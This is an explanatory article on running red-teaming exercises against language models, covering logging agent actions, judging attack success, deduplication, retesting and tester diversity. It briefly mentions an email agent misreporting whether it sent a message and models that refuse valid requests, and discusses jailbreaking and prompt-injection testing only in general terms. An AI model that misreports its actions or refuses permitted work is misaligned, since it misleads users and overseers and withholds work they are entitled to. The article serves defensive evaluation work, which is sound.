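*How Salesforce Builds Reproducible Red Teaming Infrastructure* recommends letting many teams read the logged data but only a few edit it. Each item should have a unique identifier and a record of where it came from. Without these measures, a developer who receives a finding three weeks later may be unable to reproduce it.

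Testing an agent, a model that can use tools to take actions, requires a fuller record. The invented company's email assistant might report sending a message when it hasn't, or send one without mentioning it. A chat transcript would be misleading in both cases. The log has to include every tool the agent called, the exact instructions it passed, the result, the permissions it had and any confirmation from the user. It should also show the state of the mailbox before and after. Testers need to restore the mailbox between attempts so that changes from one don't affect the next.

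With an agent, reviewers can often define a successful attack by an observable effect, such as a message in the outbox. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from attacks, takes this approach and does not count an attack as successful if the agent only reads the malicious content. The researchers checked samples of their two automated judges' decisions against the agents' activity logs, and agreed with 94% of one judge's and 98% of the other's. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success although the required effect had not occurred. Human reviewers would also do well to check that the effect occurred before they record a success.

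### Describing a finding

A log of conversations is not yet a list of findings. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the scheme that Microsoft's standing red team uses to turn one into the other. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Its scheme has five parts:

- The system is the model or application under test.
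- The actor is the person whom the tester imitates, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- The technique is what the tester did. Microsoft divides this further into tactics (the broad stages of an attack), techniques (the methods) and procedures (the exact steps for repeating it).
- The weakness is the flaw that made the failure possible.
- The impact is the harm that could follow.

In one of Microsoft's cases, the actor was an average user and there was no attack. The team had an image generator produce 50 images for each of several prompts describing people, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without specifying gender, and labelled them by hand. In another case, an attacker could use a malicious video file to reach a company's internal systems. The weakness was an outdated video component, so training the AI model would not have fixed it. Separating the weakness from its impact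 helps send a finding to the people who can repair it.

A harmless invented finding illustrates the scheme. The Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and readers work out which from the verb or the context. An employee of the invented company plays a bakery owner. On Monday, a customer who has ordered a cake for Tuesday sends a short email in Hindi asking about "*kal*'s cake". The assistant takes *kal* to mean "yesterday" and drafts an apology for forgetting the cake. The employee's first report reads, "Wrong day in Hindi. Funny, but a customer would be upset."

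After some investigation, the entry looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The release candidate's email-drafting feature, with the default system prompt |
| Actor | A bakery owner with no hostile intent |
| Technique | Ordinary use. Restore the test mailbox, open Monday's email and ask for a reply |
| Weakness | Suspected: the product gives the model only the latest email, without its date or the earlier order |
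| Impact | The owner may send a false apology, and the customer may think the cake isn't coming |

The reviewer repeats the procedure 20 times and gets the wrong day in 14 drafts, so the error is reproducible, with a failure rate of roughly 70%. A second Hindi speaker confirms that the customer clearly meant tomorrow. The severity is fairly low because the owner reads each draft before sending it, but it would be higher if the assistant sent replies by itself.

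The entry for the weakness remains a suspicion until someone tests it, which the reviewer could do by pasting the earlier order into the request. If the assistant then gets the day right, the fault probably lies in what the product passes to the model. If it still gets the day wrong, the model may need work. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers often can't tell why a prompt produced a harmful answer or which other prompts would do the same, so many real entries will be harder to diagnose than this one.

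### Deciding what counts as a success

Salesforce asked testers to report their own successes, which they could do at any point in a chat. It used these reports to calculate success rates and to run a live leaderboard with prizes. Self-reporting is quick, and the tester knows what they were trying to do. But testers often disagree with other people about whether they succeeded.

The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models reported success about 35% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the five-point scale the attackers had used. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.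 Attackers therefore seem to have judged their work somewhat differently from the reviewers, but the reviewers also disagreed a good deal among themselves.

Competition may lead testers to overrate their own results. At DEF CON in 2023, participants submitted 6,384 conversations that they believed had met a challenge, and graders accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the organisers' slides give the rate as 45.39%. Acceptance depended heavily on the task, with ITPro Today reporting success rates of 76% for faulty maths but only 45% for legal misinformation. A wrong sum is easier to recognise than a false statement about the law, which may take a lawyer to confirm. These figures come from outsiders competing for prizes. Salesforce did not publish how often reviewers overruled its employees, so it is unclear whether staff overrate their results as much.

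One of the practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that a model can respond to a request for dangerous instructions with inaccurate or fictional ones. A tester who can't tell the difference may wrongly record a serious success. A layperson could also dismiss a dull-looking answer that contains the one detail an attacker was missing.

Wan and colleagues separate whether the model carried out the request from whether the result could cause harm. A single "success" button combines these two questions. A reviewer with programming experience might be able to judge whether a piece of code could cause harm, but not whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country could. A good form would ask both questions and let reviewers say they don't know.

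### When the judge is a model

Automated judges are necessary once a log contains thousands of conversations, but they can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues had eight automated evaluators judge the same 1,040 responses from two older open models under a machine-generated attack. A human annotator's labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% against one model and 5.0% against the other. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

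All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses, and all eight accepted ten. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes identified by one of the researchers. Overall agreement therefore looks high mainly because most responses were obvious refusals. The researcher's labels are not a perfect standard either, but the result suggests that an organisation could run two or three different evaluators and have people review the cases on which they disagree, along with a small sample of the rest.

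The scoring rule also affects the measured success rate. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and its scores for the same model gave a rate of 4.6% when 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only 5 did. Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges useful for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has had to consult human experts.

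Some public contests have written rules for disputes. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* requires two of three judges to approve a success. Gray Swan, which runs contests for outsiders, used automated judging in a challenge on agents and had the UK AI Security Institute review appeals by hand. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. In practice, judges tend to get the same ambiguous cases wrong, so the gain is likely to be smaller, and voting doesn't make up for a lack of expertise among the judges.

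### Sorting findings and removing duplicates

The judges of the 200 reports at DEF CON in 2024 made quick checks first and fully examined only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. They most often rejected a report because it gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic.

That standard suits a developer deciding whether to change its documentation. It would be too strict for a company about to release a product, because one reproducible leak of a customer's records is serious even if the tester can't find a second. A better rule is to demand less evidence as the possible harm increases. The reviewers can look for a pattern themselves once they know the example is real.

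Duplicates are a separate problem. About 80% of the attacks on Anthropic's models came from roughly 50 of the 324 crowdworkers, and some workers reused a template, changing only a word or two. It helps to group findings by cause and repair instead of by wording. A report that the invented assistant got the day of a haircut wrong in Hindi looks different from the one about the cake but probably belongs in the same group. Reviewers should keep duplicates in the log because the different wordings will be useful for the retest. But they can't use the number of duplicates to estimate how common a fault is among customers, because testers copy each other and look for faults on purpose.

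Salesforce used human review, simple rules and model judges to analyse its thousands of prompts and responses. It sorted them into areas such as privacy, bias and toxicity, and calculated success and refusal rates for each to see where the model most needed work. It also ran the prompts by themselves through its existing product filters. If an attack works on the model but a filter would have blocked it, the model still has a weakness, but customers may never encounter it.

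The analysts also looked for what Salesforce calls circular refusals, in which the model declines or gives a mild warning and then answers anyway. A judge that searches only for phrases such as "I can't help" would mark these answers as safe. The analysts also checked for the opposite fault, in which the model seems harmless because it refuses valid requests.

One of the organisers' most valuable lessons was that the evaluation pipeline has to be in place before the exercise begins. This pipeline runs from the chat log through sorting and judging to the team that trains the model. Training moves quickly, so if the analysis takes a month, the developers may receive a list of faults in a model they have already replaced. An organiser can test the pipeline beforehand with a few dozen made-up conversations, including some duplicates and a circular refusal. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*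 describes fuzzai, a tool the company later built to write prompts and check responses automatically.

Salesforce used the hackathon's data to safety-train several xGen models and to improve its prompt-injection detector. It did not publish the success rates, the hours employees spent, the mix of their jobs or any figures from before and after the repairs, but it named seven prizewinners. The four who reported the most successes were an AI researcher and three people in security jobs. The prizes for the most interesting attacks went to another AI researcher, an ethics policy manager and a communications lead. Seven people are too few to prove much, but a company that rewarded only the number of successes would have overlooked the policy manager and the communications lead.

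### Repair and retest

At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to repair them. The repair might be more training, a new filter or an ordinary change to the software. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of attack and repair, partly because a repair can create new risks. Microsoft ran several such cycles on its Phi-3 models.

A second Salesforce exercise went through these steps with a coding assistant. Employees competed for a cash prize by reporting vulnerabilities, and some found that the tool might give weight to customers' gender when it wrote code to predict purchases. Cha, Lugo and Tan, in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, write that the responsible AI team then tested areas the employees' reports had not covered well enough. After the company added guardrails, problematic outputs from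 adversarial prompts fell by 90%. This is a rare before-and-after figure from an exercise that began with employees, but it is hard to interpret because Salesforce gives neither the number of prompts nor the starting rate. Salesforce also does not say whether the retest used new prompts, and a guardrail built around known prompts will do well when tested on those same prompts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to represent things worth comparing, and each has to be a valid measurement of what it represents. The first condition fails if the testers had one try per request before the repair and ten afterwards. The second can fail even when the prompts and the number of tries are identical, because a judge may make different mistakes on the two versions of the model.

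Suppose that *t* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then *st* + *f*(1 − *t*). If *t* is 20%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 2% before a repair, the measured rate is 19.6%. The repair halves *t* to 10%, but the model now explains its refusals in more detail. The judge mistakes some of these explanations for harmful content, and *f* rises to 15%. With *s* unchanged, the measured rate rises to 22.5%, so the repair appears to have made things worse even though it worked.

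Something like this can happen with real judges. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one evaluator flagged 34 of a model's responses that the human annotator had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. To guard against this, people should label a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

For the misdated cake, the product team changes the software so that the model receives the earlier emails and their dates. Someone then has to rerun the test more than once, because the fault appeared in 70% of drafts and the unrepaired assistant would pass a single retest 30% of the time. Fifty correct drafts in a row are much better evidence, though they don't show that the fault has gone. If it remained in 6% of drafts, a run of 50 correct ones would happen a little less than 5% of the time.

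The tester also tries related cases. Some emails use *parson*, another Hindi word, which can mean either two days ago or two days from now. In others, *kal* means "yesterday", to check that the repair hasn't simply taught the assistant to choose "tomorrow". Others use Hindi in Latin letters, or English, where the assistant was already doing well, to check that it hasn't got worse. The product team should not see all of these cases before it finishes the repair. The tester also looks for side effects, such as the assistant now asking every customer to confirm the date.

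The regression test then consists of the saved mailbox, the request, the variants and a rule for passing. At least 49 of 50 attempts must produce a draft that refers to Tuesday or asks which day the customer means. The company runs the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the email software changes. Someone also has to maintain the test. If a later update renames the mailbox folder and the assistant can no longer find the customer's email, it may pass by asking every time which day the customer means.

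## How much a varied group adds to threat coverage

A company that adds a lawyer to a group of engineers hopes the lawyer will find flaws the engineers would miss. Whether the lawyer does depends on how likely each person is to find each flaw and how much their searches overlap.

Suppose that tester *i* finds flaw *j* with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, and so misses it with probability 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ. If the testers work independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is the product of these second numbers. Each flaw also has a weight *w*ⱼ for its importance. The expected coverage is then:

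Σⱼ *w*ⱼ[1 − Πᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

If the weights add up to 1, the result is the expected threat coverage as a share of the whole. If every weight is 1, it is the expected number of flaws found.

The formula also gives the value of adding one more tester. For any flaw, a newcomer adds the flaw's weight multiplied by their chance of finding it and by the chance that everyone else has missed it. A mediocre tester who is the only person with any chance of finding a serious flaw can therefore add more than a brilliant jailbreaker who finds only flaws that a dozen colleagues would have found anyway.

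### A worked example

In this invented example, a product has ten equally important flaws. Six are general flaws, and each person, expert or not, has a 30% chance of finding each one. The other four are specialist flaws, each in a different field. An expert in the relevant field has a 40% chance of finding a specialist flaw, and anyone else has a 2% chance.

Twelve generalists find each general flaw with probability 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%, and each specialist flaw with probability 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. On average they find 6.8 of the ten flaws. If four experts from different fields replace four of the generalists, the chance of finding each specialist flaw rises to 1 − 0.98¹¹ × 0.6, or about 52%, and the expected total rises to 8.0.

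| Group | General flaws found, of 6 | Specialist flaws found, of 4 | Total, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 generalists | 5.9 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| 8 generalists and 4 experts in different fields | 5.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 generalists and 4 experts in the same field | 5.9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 generalists and 4 different experts who find their own flaw with probability only 0.05 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 35 generalists | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

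(Rounding makes one total differ slightly from the sum of its row.)

The company would need 35 generalists to match the mixed group of 12. But the advantage nearly disappears if the experts can't get the model to misbehave, a difficulty Anthropic's biosecurity experts had before they learned to jailbreak. The advantage also depends on how the flaws are weighted. If each specialist flaw is three times as important as a general one, the generalists cover 47% of the total weight and the mixed group 68%.

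To find a flaw, a tester has to provoke it and then recognise it, so the probability of 0.02 combines two probabilities. Suppose that generalists provoke each specialist flaw 20% of the time but recognise it in only one in ten of those cases. If an expert who never missed a flaw then read all 12 generalists' conversations, the probability of finding each specialist flaw would be 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. The expected total would be 9.6, compared with 8.0 for the mixed group. A company in this position should have its experts read the logs. If generalists hardly ever provoke the flaws, however, the experts need to do the testing themselves, because the logs will contain little for them to recognise.

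Laypeople seem to have trouble recognising dangerous content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that swung by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording. People who rate technical material, such as text about nuclear reactors, may not know enough to have a real opinion about its danger and may instead react to how alarming it sounds.

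### When testers think alike

Colleagues don't search independently, and this can matter more than their number. Suppose that only one kind of approach can reveal each general flaw in the example. For each flaw, there is a 50% chance that the company's staff tend to think of that approach, in which case each tester finds the flaw with probability 0.6. Otherwise nobody finds it. Each tester's average chance is still 0.3, but 12 testers now find only about three of the six general flaws, compared with 5.9 when they searched independently. Adding a thousand testers with the same habits would leave the total at about three.

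Shared training is one likely source of such habits. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models. One practitioner pointed out that a model may be safe in any single language but still fail when a sentence mixes several. Even a very large group of people who speak only English might never try this.

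Testers also copy each other's tricks, which can increase successful attacks while reducing the number of different flaws the group finds.

The organisers' instructions affect every tester at once. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them to name different harms at different levels of detail. The same model, set up differently, then attacked five open models under each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31).

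Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without. The original sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so these gaps may not be due to the examples or definitions. The attacker was a machine with the same expertise throughout, and people may respond differently to the same wording. The figures also measure success rate, not coverage. Still, the experiment gives organisers good reason to worry that giving everyone the same briefing, with one memorable example, will reduce the variety of a group's attacks.

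### Estimating what nobody has found

The coverage formula is useful for planning, but after a real exercise nobody knows the probabilities or has a complete list of flaws. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. They estimate this from the number of species they caught only once or twice.

Suppose that employees file 200 valid reports, and 30 of the flaws they describe appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next report will describe a new flaw. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) gives the formula as the number of items seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Here that is 30/200, or 15%.

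Of the 200 reports, 30 describe a flaw that appears in none of the others. A report picked at random therefore has a 15% chance of describing a flaw that is not in the other 199, and the 201st report should have about the same chance of describing a new one.

The organisers can estimate the total number of flaws with Chao1, a method that goes back to Anne Chao's 1984 paper *Nonparametric estimation of the number of classes in a population*. If *D* is the number of distinct flaws found, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is *D* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). That gives 80 + 30²/(2 × 15), or 110, which would leave about 27% of the flaws unfound, not 15%.

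Chao1 estimates the minimum number of flaws that people like these employees could find, so the employees have probably found no more than about 73% of them. If exactly 30 flaws remain and all are equally hard to find, each would turn up in about one report in 200, and another 200 reports would have a 63% chance of including any particular one.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) explains that Good–Turing needs no assumption about how common the different flaws are. It does need independent reports from an unchanging source, and even then it is approximate. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) guarantees only that in about 96% of samples of 200, the unseen share will be less than 12.5 percentage points above its average for samples of that size. The Good–Turing estimate also has its own error.

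Both estimates assume that reports are independent, so copying makes coverage look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of the 30 flaws seen once appear in a shared spreadsheet, and a colleague repeats each attack and files a second report. Ten flaws then have one report and 35 have two. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to 10/220, or about 5%, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 110 flaws to 81, so the exercise seems almost complete even though nobody has found a new flaw.

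Other errors push the estimates upward. If the form tells testers not to report known problems, nearly every flaw will appear once and the number left to find will seem unlimited. Mistaken reports of success have a similar effect because they often have no duplicates. The organisers should therefore estimate after triage, but from a log that still contains the duplicates. They also need a consistent rule for when two reports describe the same flaw, since splitting one flaw into several makes more flaws look rare.

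The most serious limitation is that both estimates apply only to further reports from the same kind of people testing the same product. If nobody in the group speaks Hindi, flaws in the Hindi replies won't appear in the reports, and neither estimate will account for them. A new checkpoint or filter changes the product, so the count has to start again. Both methods also treat all flaws as equal. Even if only 5% of further reports are expected to be new, one of them could reveal a leak of customer records.

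It would make sense to calculate the estimates separately for engineers, support agents and other groups that have filed enough reports. If the engineers' reports have become repetitive while half of the support agents' reports are still new, the next places should go to support agents.

### What the early studies measured

Three well-known studies from 2022 to 2024 are often relevant to arguments about varied groups, but none was designed to measure how much variety among employees adds to threat coverage. Developers have also replaced the models these studies tested, so the findings are now historical evidence.

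Meta ran a series of exercises with more than 350 people for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. They were employees, contract workers and external vendors, and Meta didn't give separate numbers or results for each group. Their fields included cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning and creative writing. Meta gave everyone definitions of the risks and a few examples, then assigned each person to a subteam for one category of risk or one style of attack. This probably reduced overlap between the subteams. All the exercises targeted answers in English, although some prompts were in other languages.

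Meta measured robustness by the number of prompts each person wrote per hour that drew a violating answer. For the seven-billion-parameter model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and improvement. On average, each new version rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises.

This is good evidence that the model became harder for these people to break. It is much weaker evidence about coverage, because a model that has learned to resist this group's usual attacks may still have flaws none of them thought of. The rate could also fall because testers run out of ideas. Without a less varied group of the same size to compare, nobody can tell how much the lawyers or creative writers contributed.

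For Anthropic's 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues used crowdworkers from outside the company and estimated each worker's skill from how harmful the model's worst answers to them were. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not, so comparing one lawyer with one engineer might reveal more about those two people than about their professions. The researchers couldn't link skill to background because they had collected the data anonymously and only 115 of the 324 workers completed the demographic survey.

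The crowd also concentrated on certain harms. When reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks by topic, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Attacks aimed at lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler. Terrorism, self-harm and animal abuse came up less often, and many attacks fitted no named topic. Ganguli and colleagues note that domain experts who tested the image generator DALL-E 2 had considered copyright and trademarks, which their own study didn't uncover or consider. The experts' knowledge might explain the difference, but an image generator also raises different issues from a chatbot.

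In January 2024, Google DeepMind ran an exercise that came closer to testing the effect of testers' backgrounds. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 paid participants hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program wrote separate instructions for each attempt. These could specify the rule the model should break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate and the demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic.

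The assigned instructions steered testers to the topics the organisers chose. The researchers sorted samples of conversations from several sources into 20 themes. Gender and race bias accounted for 25% of the STAR sample, but only 4% of the sample from Anthropic's crowdworkers and 1% of the sample from DEF CON's 2023 event. Testers with looser instructions covered the themes no more evenly, and they concentrated on themes the organisers hadn't chosen.

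The red-teaming conversations still covered different topics from ordinary use. The researchers included a sample of real conversations that users had flagged because a Google model had behaved badly. Requests for advice or recommendations made up 30% of these conversations, but less than 2% of each of the three red-teaming samples. Software and image analysis made up 13% of the flagged conversations and almost none of the others. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since STAR testers targeted particular harms and couldn't upload files, whereas users may flag an answer just because it's useless. But it suggests that an employer should include people who use the product for ordinary work, whatever professions the adversarial testers come from.

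STAR also tested demographic matching. Half of the attacks against a demographic group came from its members and half from other people, with no significant difference in success rates. Matching did, however, affect how people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases. For other judges, the paper's text gives 30% but its table gives 39%, which fits better with the separate results for the two rules. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes.

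So background seems to have mattered more for recognising a flaw than for provoking one. This is one study of two kinds of harm, and in-group testers may have found different flaws even though their overall rate was the same. The study also covered demographic identity, not professional knowledge, and a chemist might well be better at provoking chemistry-related flaws. Still, the result supports having a varied group of reviewers even when the testers are varied.

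In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from a stereotyped group made 82 attacks, of which reviewers judged 52 (63%) successful and 14 ambiguous. Because all 20 belonged to the group, we can't tell from the success rate whether other people would have done worse.

Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions may prevent experts from using what they know, so it may be better to offer the instructions as starting points. For example, an employment lawyer who has to attack a random combination of rule, topic and style might never get to the legal questions the company invited them to test.

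### Recent exercises with mixed groups

Several recent red-teaming exercises in medicine used deliberately mixed teams. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals from outside OpenAI. The participants wrote 376 prompts and tried them on several versions of ChatGPT. The researchers later added GPT-4o, released after the event. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate.

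One finding shows how different kinds of knowledge can combine. A doctor asked for a history of a patient's present illness, and the model also invented a social history. The fictional white patient had a supportive family and a teaching job, while the fictional Black patient was divorced and lived alone. A layperson who saw both answers could have spotted the racial pattern, but the clinical reviewer also noticed that the doctor hadn't asked for a social history.

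Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, divided 46 conference participants into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The participants acted as well-meaning clinicians and in about two hours found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. One participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelling the copies as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o reported that the spine was now much straighter. Anyone could see the error, but it probably took a clinician to think of the test. In another case, the model recommended a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms suggested sciatica or bursitis. A non-clinician might have accepted that answer.

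The organisers reran all the prompts two to four months later, and many of the faults didn't reappear, sometimes even on the model where a participant had first reported them. Some may have been one-off answers, and others may have disappeared when the developers updated their models, so the figure of 32 is hard to compare with any other group's.

The exercise closest to employee red teaming took place at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in November 2024. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes how 42 people from the institute and other organisations tested GPT4DFCI, an internal chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. The chatbot was already in use, so this wasn't a test before release. The organisers formed four teams, each with a mix of degrees, career stages and fields. In two hours, the teams made 156 recorded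 attempts to extract protected text. They got short passages from novels in 23% of the literary attempts but no text from news or scientific articles. The paper doesn't separate the employees' results from the visitors'.

All three exercises found faults that plausibly needed expertise to find, but none included an unmixed team for comparison. The organisers can't know whether 42 security engineers would have extracted more text, or whether 46 clinicians would have found more bad advice. Microsoft's second round on Bing Chat has the same problem, because it uncovered new risks with a larger group but also tested a different system. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of the medical literature, credits mixed expertise with "a more comprehensive identification" of weaknesses, but these three exercises can't show whether this is true.

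There are also reasonable arguments for including laypeople. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that they can reveal unexpected uses and cultural or linguistic failures that experts wouldn't anticipate. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) offers some support from an experiment in which a language model wrote attacks in the role of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. Both roles produced more varied prompts than an existing automated method. Attacks using only expert personas succeeded 16% of the time, about 45% more often than that method, while attacks using ordinary-user personas succeeded less often than the method.

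A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), again found that personas could raise the success rate while keeping the prompts varied, and added an interface that lets people write their own personas. A model playing a nurse doesn't have a nurse's experience, so neither paper can establish what real nurses would add. But the earlier result is a reason not to choose testers by success rate alone, since doing so would have excluded the ordinary users, whose prompts were more varied than those of the existing method.

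No public study appears to have isolated the effect of varied expertise among employees. Feffer and colleagues collected 38 exercises with human testers and grouped the participants by expertise as expert red teamers, domain experts, crowdworkers or the general public, with no separate category for employees.

### A trial among employees

A large company could run the missing study with about 80 employees. Forty would be generalists, and the other 40 would be experts, ten from each of four fields. The company can't randomly assign expertise, so the experts may also differ from the generalists in seniority, confidence or skill with chatbots. Comparing each expert's results inside and outside their own field can control for much of this.

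Before recruiting anyone, the company would ask an independent panel to plant 40 flaws in a test version of the product, 24 of them general and four in each specialist field. The panel should base these flaws on real incidents. If the organisers invented flaws to suit experts they had already recruited, the test's design would guarantee that the experts did better. Testers might also find flaws that the panel didn't plant, which the company should count separately.

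Every employee would get the same short training in jailbreaking and spend six hours alone with the same frozen version of the model, without seeing anyone else's attempts. Half of the people in each group, chosen at random, would get instructions with worked examples, and half would get none. This would test whether shared examples narrow the range of attacks people try.

Two groups of reviewers, one of generalists and one of experts in the relevant fields, would then read all the conversations without knowing who had written them. If the experts found many specialist flaws in the generalists' logs, the company would know that recognising flaws was the main obstacle and that it could use its experts to read logs. The reviewers would need written criteria beforehand, since Wan and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator could change which of two models looked safer.

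With the probabilities from the worked example, the 40 experts would find a flaw in about 64 of their 160 chances in their own field and in about ten of their 480 chances in the other three. A difference that large would be easy to see, and a much smaller one would suggest that the example exaggerates the value of experts.

An analyst could also use the logs to assemble hypothetical groups of 12 testers. Some would contain only generalists, some would include four experts from different fields, and some would include four from the same field. For each group, the analyst would add up the panel's preset weights for the flaws that at least one member had found. If these groups covered less than the formula predicts from the individual success rates, the shortfall would measure how much the testers thought alike.

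The members of imaginary groups can't talk to each other, and conversation might help colleagues combine their knowledge or might just spread the same few tricks. The company would therefore have to repeat the comparison with real teams and new flaws. With ten planted flaws, it would need about 11 generalist teams and 11 mixed teams of 12 people each, or 264 people in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the example at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 flaws in the same proportions, four teams of each kind might be enough if everyone had time to look for all of the flaws. The company should plan for a few more teams because real testers also differ in skill.

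## Rewards, working time and care for the testers

Eighty employees who each test a model for six hours use 480 hours of working time. The organisers have to get those hours from the employees' managers and then persuade the testers to spend them on hard problems as well as easy ones. Some of the work can also harm the testers.

### Why people attack language models

The most detailed evidence on motives comes mainly from people who tested models without being asked. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. The researchers started with the most active members of online jailbreaking discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' jobs ranged from distinguished engineer to inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

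Most of them did it for fun or out of curiosity. One described falling into "a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Many were also worried about harm, including one who wanted to show people that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Some also had outside motives, such as a job in security research, the hope of getting one, or attention online.

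These motives can make testers work hard, but they don't direct them to the most serious faults. Some interviewees played games such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. One didn't think it mattered if a model said racist things, while others named bias as a harm. An employer can't rely on curiosity to get testers to check routine matters, such as whether an assistant gets Indian notice periods right.

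The interviewees had also chosen this hobby, so they may differ from an accountant whose manager nominated her. Learning might appeal more to someone like her. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 outsiders, most of them students, job seekers or office workers, attacked chatbots for up to 45 minutes each. Many were surprised at how easily they could manipulate the models and were glad to have learned this. Fourteen said the session was too short.

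Employees also need time and their manager's consent. The hobbyists typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and could do that in their free time. If a support agent with a 40-hour week tests for six hours but still has to answer the usual number of customers, she is in effect working a 46-hour week. Her manager should agree to the hours beforehand and lower her target. Charging the hours to the product team would also help, so that her own department doesn't lose money by releasing her.

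### How a prize for successes distorts effort

Suppose a company pays a reward *v*, such as $50, for each successful attack. If an attack takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, the tester can expect to earn *pv*/*t* an hour.

An easy attack takes five minutes and succeeds half the time, so a tester averages six successes an hour. A specialist attack takes two hours and succeeds 30% of the time, or 0.15 successes an hour. At $50 per success, a tester would earn $300 an hour from easy attacks and $7.50 from specialist ones. A specialist success would have to pay $2,000, 40 times as much, to match the hourly earnings from easy attacks. A leaderboard that counts successes, like the one Salesforce used, creates the same incentive to choose easy attacks, even without money.

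Even a $2,000 reward might not be enough for a cautious tester. Someone who makes four specialist attempts in an eight-hour day would earn $2,400 on average, but has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of earning nothing. A colleague who spends the day on easy attacks would earn the same on average and is almost certain to earn close to that amount.

The factor of 40 makes up for the difference in effort. It doesn't mean that a specialist finding is 40 times as important. The company may not need to pay 40 times as much for one, because many of the easy successes will be repeats. If only one in 20 reveals a new flaw, easy attacks produce 0.3 new findings an hour. If every specialist success is new, the reward for one then has to be only twice the reward for a new easy finding. Removing duplicates before paying anyone therefore corrects most of the distortion.

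### Four ways to reward testers

| Scheme | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by severity | Work on serious harms | Testers have a reason to exaggerate, and the judges need expert knowledge |
| First report only | A search for new flaws | Testers rush and keep their ideas to themselves |
| Team prizes | Sharing of skills | Some members may leave the work to others |
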